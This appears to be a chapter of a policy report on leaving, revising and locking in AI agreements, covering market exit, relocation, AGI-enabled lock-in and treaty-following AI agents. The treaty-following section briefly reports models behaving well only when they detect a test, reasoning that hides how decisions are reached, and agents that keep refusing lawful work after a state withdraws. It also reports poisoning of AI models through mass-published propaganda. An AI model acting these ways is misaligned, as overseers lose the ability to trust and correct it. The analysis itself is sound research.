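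Companies are more likely to carry out a threat to withdraw a product if it earns them little. Google, whose main business was search, threatened in 2021 to withdraw its search engine from Australia over a law requiring payments to news publishers, but stayed. Meta, which depended little on news, removed it from Facebook in Australia for about a week over the same law, and in 2023 removed it from its platforms in Canada over a similar one.

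Suppose a company sells €100 billion of services a year worldwide and makes €5 billion of profit in the EU. Leaving the EU would make financial sense only if compliance cost more than €5 billion a year. The largest fine under the AI Act would be €3 billion, so even a company that expected that fine would lose more from a year outside the market. The power to remove a model from the market is therefore a greater threat than the fine. But a start-up with few European customers might well leave.

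A company that withdraws a model is still liable for what it did while the model was on sale. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a total of ten years. A company whose violation ended in January 2027 could then face a fine until January 2037.

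A firm's product may also stay in use after the firm leaves. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU but a European company builds the model into its own product, that company takes on the provider's duties. Users can also get around a block. OpenAI shut off ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks in 2023 after an order from the data protection authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output roughly halved for two working days and then recovered. Use of tools that hide a user's location rose.

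### When one market's rules spread worldwide

A company that stays in a large market may follow that market's rules everywhere it operates. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. It depends on the market being too valuable to leave, and on separate versions of a product costing more than a single version that meets the strict rules.

Suppose a company would spend €500 million to train a separate model for Europe, but would lose €100 million in other markets if it followed the European training rules everywhere. It would train one model to European standards for all its markets. If the rule only required a label on AI-generated images, a separate European version of the app might cost €2 million, and the company would probably leave the label off elsewhere.

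Rules on how developers train and test a model are therefore more likely to spread than rules on what an app displays. The advantage is smaller if a developer can comply by holding back one version of a model, as Meta did with Llama. An AI agreement is most likely to affect companies in non-member states if it regulates the steps that a developer takes once for all its customers.

### Moving operations abroad

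A laboratory that moved from Paris to Texas would escape French employment law but not the AI Act, as long as it still sold in the EU. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, notes that the Act also covers a foreign provider if organisations in the EU use its systems' output. A foreign provider of a general-purpose model must normally also appoint a representative in the EU for the authorities to deal with.

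Moving would be much more useful for escaping a limit on training, because such a limit would normally apply to the place where the computers are. The choice of what a rule applies to decides which exits it leaves open:

| The rule applies to | Firm trains abroad but still sells here | Firm trains here but stops selling here |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a member's territory | Firm escapes | Rule still applies |
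| Selling in a member's market | Rule still applies | Firm escapes |
| Using chips sold under a licence | Rule still applies to those chips | Rule still applies to those chips |

The best measurements of whether regulation makes companies move come from environmental law. Rema Hanna's *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010) found that American multinationals subject to tighter air-pollution rules increased their foreign assets by about 5% and their foreign output by about 9%, which is a real but limited shift.

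Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found even less movement in *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies* (2022). They compared 1,122 companies' emissions inside and outside Europe between 2007 and 2014, and found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had pushed emissions abroad. But carbon prices were low for much of that time, and the EU gave many free permits to the industries it thought most likely to leave.

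Small companies may disappear from a market instead of relocating. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated that the EU's data protection law caused about a third of them to leave and halved the number of new ones being added.

These results apply only partly to AI. A steelworks stays where it is for decades, whereas a developer can copy a trained model to another country in hours and rent a data centre there. Moving a large training run is harder, because it requires power, chips and permission to export them, and many engineers would not want to relocate. But the benefit of moving could be far greater than a saving on pollution controls. A company that believed it was a year from superintelligence might move to avoid a cap on training. The evidence suggests that ordinary product rules will cause little relocation, but it gives almost no indication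 of how firms would respond to a cap.

### Leaving the field

A company could also stop building frontier AI. It would remain liable for past violations and bound by its contracts, but its models and the people who made them might move elsewhere.

Inflection AI, a start-up, was one of the seven companies that made the 2023 promises to the White House. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection's promise still stood, but the team that could have built a dangerous model now worked for Microsoft. Little was lost, because Microsoft had made the same promise, but a company that hadn't could have gained the same ability by making the same deal.

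Alais argues that if Anthropic left the field, the race would continue under companies with weaker safety commitments. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its pause. The argument is plausible, but it is convenient for any company that wants to continue, since each can regard itself as the responsible one. It also doesn't account for the possibility that a leading company's exit could relieve some of the pressure on its rivals. Drafters shouldn't rely on voluntary departures for safety, but they needn't accept that every company's continued participation makes the world safer.

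### When a company's own state withdraws

National laws stay in force after a state withdraws from a treaty, so how soon its companies are free depends on the kind of rule that binds them. In the United States, a cap on training set by statute would last until Congress repealed it, but a president could revoke one set by executive order in a day. President Biden issued an order in 2023 that required developers to report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

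Once the national rule was gone, the companies would no longer be bound by it at home, but they would still face restrictions in the remaining members' markets. If those members admitted only models trained within the cap, an American company would have to choose between training a larger model and keeping its customers in those countries.

A company that would gain from its state's withdrawal has a strong incentive to lobby for it. If withdrawal would be worth $20 billion to the company, raising the chance of it by one percentage point is worth $200 million, while most of the harm from a renewed race would fall on other people. In 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, after American manufacturers had complained for years that international postal charges favoured Chinese sellers. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, publicly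 urged the American government to defend technology companies against EU fines.

Companies can also argue for staying. In 2017 ExxonMobil and many other large companies urged President Trump to keep the United States in the Paris Agreement, but he announced the withdrawal anyway. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation. A laboratory that had already complied with a cap would have good reason to oppose an exit that freed its less careful competitors from the cap. It would be more likely to oppose the exit if inspections had convinced it that those competitors were complying too.

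### What a drafter can do

A drafter can make promises slower to weaken by requiring advance public notice of changes. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires the board to approve any change after consulting a trust set up to oversee the company's mission. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, but there is no minimum notice period. Version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced it, and the version history on its website lists three more revisions by 26 May.

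A rule could instead require a company to publish any weakening of its safeguards ninety days in advance and keep the existing safeguards in place until then. The company could still strengthen them immediately. The outside auditor could judge which changes count as weakening, and a regulator could allow a faster change in an emergency. The notice period would give customers, staff and governments time to object, and rival companies time to say whether they would keep their own promises. The rule has to be in a law or a contract, because otherwise the company could delete it without notice.

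Making market access conditional on meeting certain obligations can influence even companies that never agreed to them. This works best if members act together, because a company might abandon a country that provides 1% of its profit, but not a group of countries that provides 30%. The obligations should cover all of a company's frontier models, including those it uses only internally. Otherwise it could sell a harmless model to the members while training a forbidden one elsewhere. The threat of losing market access would still be weak against a laboratory that could survive on sales in its home market, or one that expected superintelligence to be worth more than all its present sales.

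Licences can keep obligations in place when a company is sold or moves. In the United States, for example, nobody may transfer a reactor's licence, even through a change in who controls the company, without the nuclear regulator's written consent. An AI company should likewise need its regulator's consent before it moves a model's weights abroad or transfers most of its research team. A rule triggered only by the sale of shares would have missed the Inflection deal. The new owner would have to accept the existing licence conditions, including inspections and limits on how it used the model.

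This is easiest to enforce if the new owner or data centre is in another member state. Inspectors may have no access in a non-member state, and nobody can reliably recall a model once copies are there. The regulator should therefore decide whether to allow a transfer before it happens, and could hold a large deposit that the company would lose if it moved the model without permission.

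## Judging whether an agreement could become permanent

Institutions often last a long time without anyone making them permanent. The political scientist Paul Pierson explained why in a 2000 article on path dependence, the tendency of early choices to narrow later ones. One cause is increasing returns, where an arrangement becomes more useful as more people adopt it. If thirty countries use the same format for AI safety tests, the thirty-first has good reason to use it too, even if another format would be better.

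Pierson illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. After one red draw, the chance of drawing red again is two-thirds, and after three in a row it is four-fifths. The proportion of red balls eventually stabilises at a level that largely depends on the first few draws.

Sunk costs also favour the existing arrangement, because a replacement would need new spending. In many state pension schemes, today's workers pay today's pensioners. Switching to individual savings would require one generation to pay for its parents' pensions while saving for its own. Pierson found that a scheme's age affected how easily governments could cut it. Margaret Thatcher's government cut back a British earnings-related pension that was less than ten years old, while the much older American system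 remained largely intact through the Reagan years.

People who benefit from an arrangement may be able to block changes to it. Five countries have held permanent seats and vetoes on the UN Security Council since 1945, and an amendment to the UN Charter takes effect only if all five ratify it.

Pierson did not think that any of this could make an institution permanent. Change continues within limits until something overwhelms whatever keeps the institution in place. Wars, inventions and the deaths of leaders have often done so. Advanced AI might make an agreement permanent if it protected the agreement from such shocks.

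### The argument that AGI makes lock-in possible

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, could give institutions this protection. They think people could use AGI to build an institution that pursued a chosen set of goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They argue that this would be feasible but say little about how likely it is.

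The institution would first have to preserve its goals exactly. A written constitution contains too little detail to settle cases its drafters never imagined, and nobody can ask them once they are dead. An institution could instead store an AI mind that had spent a long time learning what the founders meant, and ask it new questions. Computers can protect such a mind against copying errors by comparing several copies. If each copy of a binary digit has a 1% chance of being wrong and the majority version counts as correct, three copies give the wrong answer about 0.03% of the time, and five copies about 0.001%. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them in different parts of the world.

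The institution would then have to act on those goals faithfully. Today an institution must employ people, who also want things like safety and status. AGI systems could replace them if developers knew how to make the systems reliably pursue the intended goals, a problem known as alignment. Nobody has solved it, but Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version, in which the systems don't have to be more capable than humans and their values only have to be close to the founders'. The systems could also be slow and expensive, since a dominant institution could ban better rivals.

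Systems that keep learning might still drift away from their goals. The institution could regularly reset them to an earlier, tested state, or restart several copies of the original mind and let them judge hard cases by majority vote. If some argument reliably changed the systems' values, the institution could block their access to it. If the risk of drift seemed serious enough, it could stop all progress in philosophy and technology.

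Finally, the institution would need enough power that nobody could overthrow it. If most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and armed it, its AGI workers could outnumber humans and do everything it depended on, from generating electricity to commanding troops, so a strike or mutiny would no longer threaten it. It would have to watch people only closely enough to stop them from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival of similar strength, or escaping to settle other parts of space.

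Each part of the argument removes something that has ended regimes in the past:

| Cause of collapse | Example | How AGI could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure from outside | Nazi Germany's "thousand-year" empire lost a war after 12 years | An institution that covers the world has no outside |
| Death and succession | Soviet and Chinese policy changed after Stalin and Mao died | AI systems do not age, and copies survive accidents |
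| New technology and ideas | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant institution could control new technology |
| Coups and revolutions | Romania's army turned against Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989 | Loyal AI systems replace soldiers and police |

### How well the argument holds up

The table leaves out causes nobody has thought of, and over a million years those matter. An institution with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years. Its yearly risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million for it to have an even chance of lasting a million years. Removing all four causes would not be enough if a fifth struck once every thousand years on average. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift. They are more confident that an institution could preserve its goals and hold on to power than that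 its AI systems would stay faithful.

The threat from natural disasters is easier to assess. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural causes have a one in 10,000 chance per century of wiping out humanity or permanently ending civilisation. At that rate, civilisation would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a million years, so the institution would have to be sturdier than that. It probably would be, because asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by blocking sunlight and killing crops, and machines could run on nuclear power.

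Constant surveillance could become affordable within a few decades. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. Using it to watch one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, more than six times the world's average income. But the price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the annual cost would fall to about $2,400 after twenty years, and AGI might have made the world much richer by then. Finnveden and colleagues also think much lighter surveillance would probably be enough.

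Ending death might matter less than it seems. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg found that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so the argument for lock-in relies mainly on loyal AI forces and the absence of outside rivals.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that people will solve alignment. But if they don't, ordinary politics may not continue. Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI systems would more likely end up ruling the world, which could also be a form of lock-in.

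It is also unclear whether anyone would choose to build such an institution. Most people may not want to create something they could never change, but they could end up with one gradually, by securing stability for a few decades and then extending it. If AGI brought a century's worth of upheaval within a few years, leaders might want a great deal of stability just to keep their positions for their own lifetimes.

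Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as any event after which far fewer futures remain likely, even if those in power could still change course but never will. Drafters can influence what future governments will be able to do, but can do little about what they will want.

### Treaties that AI enforces

An agreement could be locked in without a world government. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, explains how AI could enforce a constitution or treaty indefinitely. A government would train an AGI to understand the text and aim to enforce it. The government would also build all its military and police AI systems to obey the text and consult the AGI in disputes. It could reload the original AGI to check whether later versions had drifted, which MacAskill compares to being able to ask James Madison and Alexander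 Hamilton what the American constitution means.

Two countries could do the same with a treaty if each could verify that the other's military and police systems obeyed it. MacAskill expects that better methods of reading an AI's internal workings could make this possible in principle. Some treaties of this kind, though not necessarily permanent ones, could benefit both sides by preventing war.

Such a treaty could still contain a withdrawal clause. But if the enforcing AGI concluded that a government giving notice had not met the clause's conditions, that government's own army would side with the treaty. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI's ability to make binding commitments can backfire by removing any way to change course when the stakes are high. The same ability could also help one side extort concessions from another.

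The holders of the exit right may also change. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences someone has chosen. A regime that could design its citizens to approve of it would not need to monitor them, because none would want to rebel or leave.

A modest agreement could also become permanent without anyone planning it. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can secure their power for ten years. They use those years to secure the next twenty, then those twenty to secure the next forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

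Suppose a regime has a 90% chance of surviving each term. If every term lasts ten years, the regime has about a 35% chance of lasting a century and practically no chance of lasting ten thousand years. If the first term lasts ten years and each later term is twice as long as the one before, ten terms cover 10,230 years, and the regime still has about a 35% chance of surviving them all.

The numbers are invented, and no past regime is known to have kept doubling its security like this. But an emergency AI agreement could begin the same process if it gave a small group control over the world's chips and that control helped the group keep its powers after the emergency ended. MacAskill therefore suggests in *How to make the future better* that major new AI institutions should be explicitly temporary.

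### AI agents that obey a treaty

A milder idea is to bind only the AI agents that governments use in their own work. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents that carry out their government's instructions except where doing so would breach a chosen treaty. Before acting, an agent would find the relevant provisions and work out how they apply. If the text was unclear, it would consult other sources, such as the rulings of the treaty's tribunal. It would then estimate the risk of a breach and refuse to act if that risk exceeded an agreed level.

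If officials could not order AI agents to cheat, governments could rely on one another's promises with fewer intrusive inspections. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly proposes that the United States write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American AI systems should behave. It notes that training sometimes fails to produce the behaviour developers intended.

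The same problem could undermine treaty-following agents. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that a model may behave well only because it has detected a test, and that its written reasoning may not show how it reached a decision. Governments could also try to mislead one another's agents by flooding the internet with false accounts of how members have applied a treaty, because treaty law lets that later practice affect what the text means. The paper describes a network that published as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, apparently to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time.

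*Treaty-Following AI* lists withdrawal among its open questions. Agents built to follow a fixed text would keep refusing to do what the treaty prohibited after their state had lawfully withdrawn, until engineers retrained or replaced them. A government that relied on such agents for most of its work could therefore be unable to do things the treaty no longer prohibited.

Agents could instead follow a treaty only while it binds their state, but they would need a way to know when it no longer did. They could check an official list of members, but whoever kept the list could delay a departure. Or they could judge for themselves whether the withdrawal was valid, but an agent might conclude that no extraordinary event had occurred and continue to refuse.

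A treaty of this kind should therefore specify exactly what releases the agents. The simplest rule would release them when the notice period ends, whatever they or the other members think of the departing state's reasons. The treaty should also let the state prepare replacements during that period, since the agents might otherwise treat this as a breach.

A harder problem arises if the agents help to develop new AI. *Treaty-Following AI* considers whether they should ensure that all later models also follow the original treaty, and warns that the access and authority they would need could be dangerous if the agents were misaligned. Binding later models to the treaty would also make leaving much harder. A government that wanted models free of the treaty would have to build them without its best AI research agents, which might be working to stop it.

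The paper suggests a human tribunal that could update the treaty's interpretation, so that agents would not be bound to one old text forever. If the tribunal's rulings moved too far from what the members wanted, some might withdraw. The possibility of withdrawal can check the tribunal only if the agents let members leave.

### Deals that must come early or never

Some agreements are useful only if nobody can leave once the outcome is known. Fire insurance, for example, works only if the homeowner buys it before a fire and the insurer cannot cancel it afterwards. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this reasoning to the period before AGI transforms the economy, when major powers do not yet know which of them will come out ahead.

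In its main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an equal chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser only 1. The paper assumes that governments care about proportional gains, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth only as much to each of them as this guaranteed amount:

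*√(10,000 × 1) = 100 units*

An agreement to share equally would guarantee each of them 5,000 units. But if the American chance of winning rose to 95%, the gamble would be worth about 6,300 units to the United States, and it would refuse an equal split. It might still accept a larger share, but once it had won, it would have nothing to gain from sharing.

The result depends heavily on how governments value resources. If each additional unit were worth as much as the last, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units and neither side would gain from the deal. A government determined to spread its ideology as widely as possible might value resources this way.

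The winner would also want to break the deal as soon as it could. Forethought considers several ways to prevent this, including AI systems that retaliate automatically and a jointly built military force under AI control. It is more hopeful than not that something could work, but fairly unsure. A shorter deal would limit the harm from a mistake, though both sides might then race to be stronger when it expired.

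The main objection is that governments would make enormous, lasting decisions before they understood them. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. As safeguards, Forethought suggests capping how much anyone can commit and letting an agreed future AI model cancel a deal if it was badly conceived.

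Readers of a forum summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), proposed alternatives. Owen Cotton-Barratt doubted that anyone yet knew what a wise deal would look like, and suggested that the parties agree only on general principles and trust wiser people to fill in the terms later. Another reader wanted the United States and China to build a single superintelligence together. Michael Dickens preferred that they agree not to build one until there was broad consensus on how to do it safely. Dickens's proposal leaves the most room to correct mistakes, because a pause only postpones deciding how to divide the future, while a joint superintelligence might settle it.

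### Whether exit rights protect against lock-in

One view is that a right to leave protects against mistaken rules and against a small group taking control of the body in charge. States that left could try a different policy, and everyone could compare the results, which would be impossible if nobody could leave. There is some historical evidence that such comparisons matter. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in other societies were obviously richer and happier.

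But leaving could itself cause lock-in. If a major power left a treaty that limited AI development, it might restart a race, and the winner could become strong enough to impose its own rule on everyone else. MacAskill thinks that even a small lead could become decisive, and that a dominant country or alliance would probably take steps to stay dominant. An exit right therefore reduces the total risk of lock-in only if:

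*chance of a bad, lasting regime × chance that leaving would end it > added chance of a race × chance that the winner locks in its rule*

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the treaty produces a bad, lasting regime, and a 30% chance that leaving would end it. The exit right then prevents lock-in 3% of the time. If the right also raises the chance of a race by 20 percentage points, and the winner has a 25% chance of locking in its rule, it causes lock-in 5% of the time and does more harm than good. If leaving instead had a 60% chance of ending a bad regime, the right would prevent lock-in 6% of the time and be worth having. Nobody has reliable estimates of these probabilities, so people who share the same fears can reasonably disagree about exit rights.

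Others doubt that exit would help in the worst cases. A regime that covers the whole world can still reach a former member, and a notice of withdrawal may change nothing if AI systems enforce the rules. Exit rights are therefore a poor substitute for limiting a regime's power, and they seem most useful early on, while there are still independent outsiders and governments still control their own forces.

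There is also a case for making some commitments last. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people might want to protect basic human rights for a very long time, and that some stability may be needed to keep worse values from taking over later. The danger is that every government thinks its own values deserve this protection. Finnveden and colleagues therefore favour institutions that resist all change except through a few processes that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. A commitment to free elections is easier to defend than a commitment to one AI policy, because later generations could use elections to correct mistakes.

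### Four tests for permanence

Together, these arguments suggest four questions to ask about any AI agreement. The questions are not an established standard, and nobody has tested them on a large set of treaties.

1. Is there an outside to leave for? A former member needs other states to trade with and some way to get the technology it wants. If the agreement covers every supplier or punishes outsiders, leaving achieves little.
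2. Can the agreement enforce its rules without its members' continued help? An agreement that relies on its members for money, inspectors and troops fails when they stop providing them. One that relies on AI systems or automatic controls on chips may not.
3. Does the ability to leave shrink with time? A drafter can compare what leaving would cost after one year and after ten, including the loss of domestic suppliers and skilled staff.
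4. Can those who gain from the agreement block its revision? This depends on the voting rules and on who would lose from a change.

The United Nations shows why one or two worrying answers do not amount to lock-in. Nearly every state belongs to it, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can block an amendment to its charter. But it has no army or taxes of its own, so its members could let it collapse, as they did the League of Nations. The question about enforcement deserves the most weight, because as long as governments do the enforcing themselves, they can stop, whatever the text requires.

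### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention would not come close to locking its members in, even once in force. Most countries have not signed it, so a state that left would be one of many outside it. Members would implement it through their own laws and courts, and the convention itself has no means to compel them. They would not rely on it for chips or models, so leaving should not become much harder over time.

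Only the rules for revision are worrying. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so a single government could block a change. This matters little when the others can leave on three months' notice and write a new convention without that government.

### The proposed superintelligence treaty

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues is harder to judge. It would have unlimited duration, but that alone is weak evidence that it would be permanent. *Article XV*, in the version on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that treaties of unlimited duration sometimes end, as the old GATT and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty did.

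Leaving the agreement would hardly free a state to build frontier AI, because the state would lose its large chip clusters and could still face Protective Actions. It could govern itself as it liked in other matters, so it would be much less constrained than under a world government it could not leave. However, the one prohibition it could not escape would cover a technology that may affect almost everything else.

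Enforcement would depend on the members, above all the United States and China. If both lost interest, the treaty would probably collapse, which is the best reason to think it would not be locked in from the start. By halting AI development, the treaty would also hold back the AGI that makes the most extreme kinds of lock-in possible, though Finnveden and colleagues think AI well below human level in some areas might be enough. This conclusion would change if the members made all chips depend on regular approval, an option the draft leaves out, and then had an AI system approve them.

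Most members would become less able to leave over time. According to MIRI, they would have to take domestic measures that let others verify restrictions on AI research. If those restrictions worked, fewer people would learn how to train frontier models, and those who already knew would eventually retire. After twenty years, a typical member might have neither the chips nor the experts to start again. The United States and China would probably keep more of both, so their lead over everyone else would grow.

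An agreement could be very hard to revise. Under *Article XIV* of If Anyone Builds It, a third of the members must support an amendment before the others formally consider it, and every member must then accept it. If the Executive Council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a member rejects it within 90 days. Either way, a single state can block it. If each of 100 members independently had a 1% chance of objecting, an amendment would have only a 37% chance of passing.

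A majority of the Council can support changes to definitions and methods without an amendment, so it could help tighten the rules considerably, for example by lowering the number of chips that members may keep without monitoring. But ending the halt would need every member's consent because it would change the treaty's purpose. Some members might refuse even after researchers had learned to build superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues expect that some people would support a halt for other reasons, such as preventing mass unemployment, and those reasons would still apply.

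As drafted, the treaty would be very strict. Its two leading members could end it in practice, but most of the others could neither end it nor benefit from leaving. It would come much closer to lock-in if those two lost the power to stop enforcing it. Drafters who want to prevent that should keep enforcement with people whom governments can recall, and make relaxing the halt no harder than tightening it.

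## Building in ways to revise or end the agreement

Members can change an agreement without leaving it if the text includes a way to revise it. Drafters also have to decide what happens by default when members fail to agree. The outcome they choose favours the members who prefer it, because those members can get it by refusing every proposal.

| Tool | What it does | Result of deadlock | Who gains from doing nothing |
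|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Ends the agreement on a set date unless members renew it | The agreement ends | Members that want it to end |
| Review conference | Brings members together at intervals to assess the agreement | The agreement continues unchanged | Members that like the present rules |
| Amendment rule | Sets the votes needed to change the text | The text stays as it is | Any member or group large enough to block a change |
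| Interim agreement | Starts on temporary terms and requires talks on permanent ones | The temporary terms usually continue | Members that the temporary terms favour |
| Relaxation condition | Loosens the limits once members agree that a stated condition holds | The limits stay | Members that want to keep the limits |

### Why so many agreements have an end date

The typical international agreement lasts for a limited time. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2020) describes a random sample in which just over half of environmental agreements and more than 80% of economic ones had a finite duration. This is surprising if states make their promises credible by binding themselves for as long as possible.

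Uncertainty may explain why states limit an agreement's term. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, Koremenos (2001) used a formal model to show that states are more likely to choose a limited term with planned renegotiation when they are less sure how an agreement will divide the gains. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement, for example, gave each exporting country a quota that also determined its votes. Brazil and Colombia wanted to fix their large shares, while African countries with fast-growing harvests wanted room to expand. They could all sign because they would renegotiate the quotas when the term ended.

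States also learn how a treaty affects them by living under it. *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* (Haftel and Thompson, 2018) argues that governments renegotiate investment treaties when they learn more about the legal and political consequences, for example from arbitration. Members of an AI agreement would learn at least as much in the agreement's first few years, since nobody has yet lived under a cap on AI training.

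States would not all want the agreement to last the same length of time, however. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state that expects to grow stronger gives up a chance to demand better terms later when it accepts high exit costs. A country whose AI industry is catching up will therefore probably want a short agreement, while a leader that fears losing its position will probably want a long one.

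### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's decision after 25 years

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 with one scheduled decision about its future. After 25 years, its members had to decide by majority vote whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. They could not vote to end it, and the treaty had no rule for what would happen if neither option won a majority.

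The states without nuclear weapons were by far the larger group, so the vote on extending the treaty gave them unusual bargaining power. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) recounts that many of them feared an indefinite extension would let the nuclear powers keep their weapons forever without having to answer for it. Indonesia and South Africa proposed to accept the extension in exchange for a stronger review process and a set of disarmament goals. The final package, whose aim a Canadian ambassador called "permanence with accountability", included a review conference every five years, a programme that began with completing a nuclear test ban by 1996, and a resolution supporting a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

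The conference never voted on extending the treaty. Its president announced that a majority plainly existed, and the decision extends the treaty indefinitely "as a majority exists" for doing so (United Nations, 1995). Governments that disliked the extension therefore did not have to vote for it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has stayed in force, but efforts to hold its members to account have been less successful. Negotiators finished the nuclear test ban in 1996, but it has never come into force. The last three review conferences all ended without an agreed document, which one government can block because the conferences work by consensus. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States blocked agreement in 2015, and Russia objected in 2022 to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. In 2026 the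 United States insisted on criticism of Iran that Iran would not accept. The members' obligations continue even when a review fails, and the next review is in 2031.

An early draft at the 2026 conference included the principle that indefinite extension does not mean indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, but the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that the final draft omitted it. The states without nuclear weapons had used their one strong bargaining position in 1995 and received promises with no penalty for breaking them. A series of fixed extensions would have kept pressure on the nuclear-armed states, but each decision to extend would also have risked the treaty's collapse.

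States without frontier laboratories could face a similar choice in an AI treaty. They could ask for ten-year terms that renew automatically unless a majority objects. The treaty would then continue if its members deadlocked, and a dissatisfied majority could still threaten to end it.

### Intelsat's temporary terms

Intelsat was an international organisation that owned and managed a global satellite communications system. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar examine its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States had a large technological lead and wanted a quick success in the space race. In 1964 it signed interim terms with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The terms gave the United States 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%.

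In return, the United States had to call negotiations on permanent terms, in which every member would have a say. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could accept a weak position at first and expect to bargain from a stronger one later.

The interim terms included a way to break deadlocks. The most important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total, which required some European support. If members still disagreed after 60 days about matters such as budgets, contracts or launches, the extra share fell to 8.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that much, so the Europeans could only delay these decisions.

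Talks on the permanent terms began in February 1969. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise that became the basis of the text, and the final conference could amend unresolved parts by a two-thirds majority. The new terms took effect in February 1973. They capped the American share of the vote at 40%, made separate regional systems easier to set up and, after a transition, ended an American company's control of management. The interim terms stayed in force until then, so the United States kept its majority for eight and a half years.

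MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that a few allies can set up an important project quickly if they leave the hardest questions for later. Intelsat's interim agreement came only two years after the American law that began the process. The United States gave up long-term influence in exchange for speed and control over early choices, such as the type of satellite. A similar trade might work for AGI if the early decisions matter most.

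They acknowledge that the United States may be less willing to make this exchange if it expects its lead to grow. The most important difference between the two cases is that the member favoured by Intelsat's interim terms grew weaker over time, whereas AGI could make the leading member so strong that it had no reason to renegotiate. AGI would also matter more to armed forces than communications satellites did. But the United States depends on allies for essential chipmaking, so those allies would start with more bargaining power than the Europeans had in 1964.

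### An AGI project on interim terms

MacAskill later drafted a treaty on this model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Nine democracies would found a joint project to build AGI. The treaty would be interim, and members would make definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

The draft has no consequence for missing that deadline. If the interim terms continued, the United States would keep its 52% of the votes, so it would gain from stalling. By then AGI might have existed for five years, long enough for the balance of power to change completely. The other founders would have some protection, since each would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres.

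Amendments would need two-thirds of the vote, so the United States could block any of them. It could pass one with the support of all the other founders, whose 15% would bring the total to 67%. But companies could buy some of the remaining shares, and these would carry no votes. If companies bought all 23% of the shares on offer and only countries' shares counted, the American share of the vote would be:

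*52 / (100 − 23) = 67.5%*

The United States could then amend the treaty alone. In MacAskill's summary of the plan, major decisions also require the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, which would prevent this, but the draft treaty text omits that requirement. A drafter should restore it, and could also make the American share fall automatically to 40% if members missed the deadline. The United States, which the interim terms favour, would then have a reason to finish the talks.

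### The Council of Europe convention's two vetoes

Changing the Council of Europe's AI convention would be much harder than leaving it. Article 28 allows any party, the Conference of the Parties, or the Committee of Ministers (made up of the Council's member governments) to propose an amendment. The Committee must approve the amendment, which then takes effect thirty days after every party has accepted it.

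An amendment can therefore fail in two places. The Committee includes governments that have not joined the convention, and they could help block a change to rules that do not bind them. The European Union, the only signatory known to have ratified, is not a member of the Council, so it has no vote of its own in the Committee, although its member states do. If the United States and Japan joined, they would have even less influence there, because they would have no vote at all.

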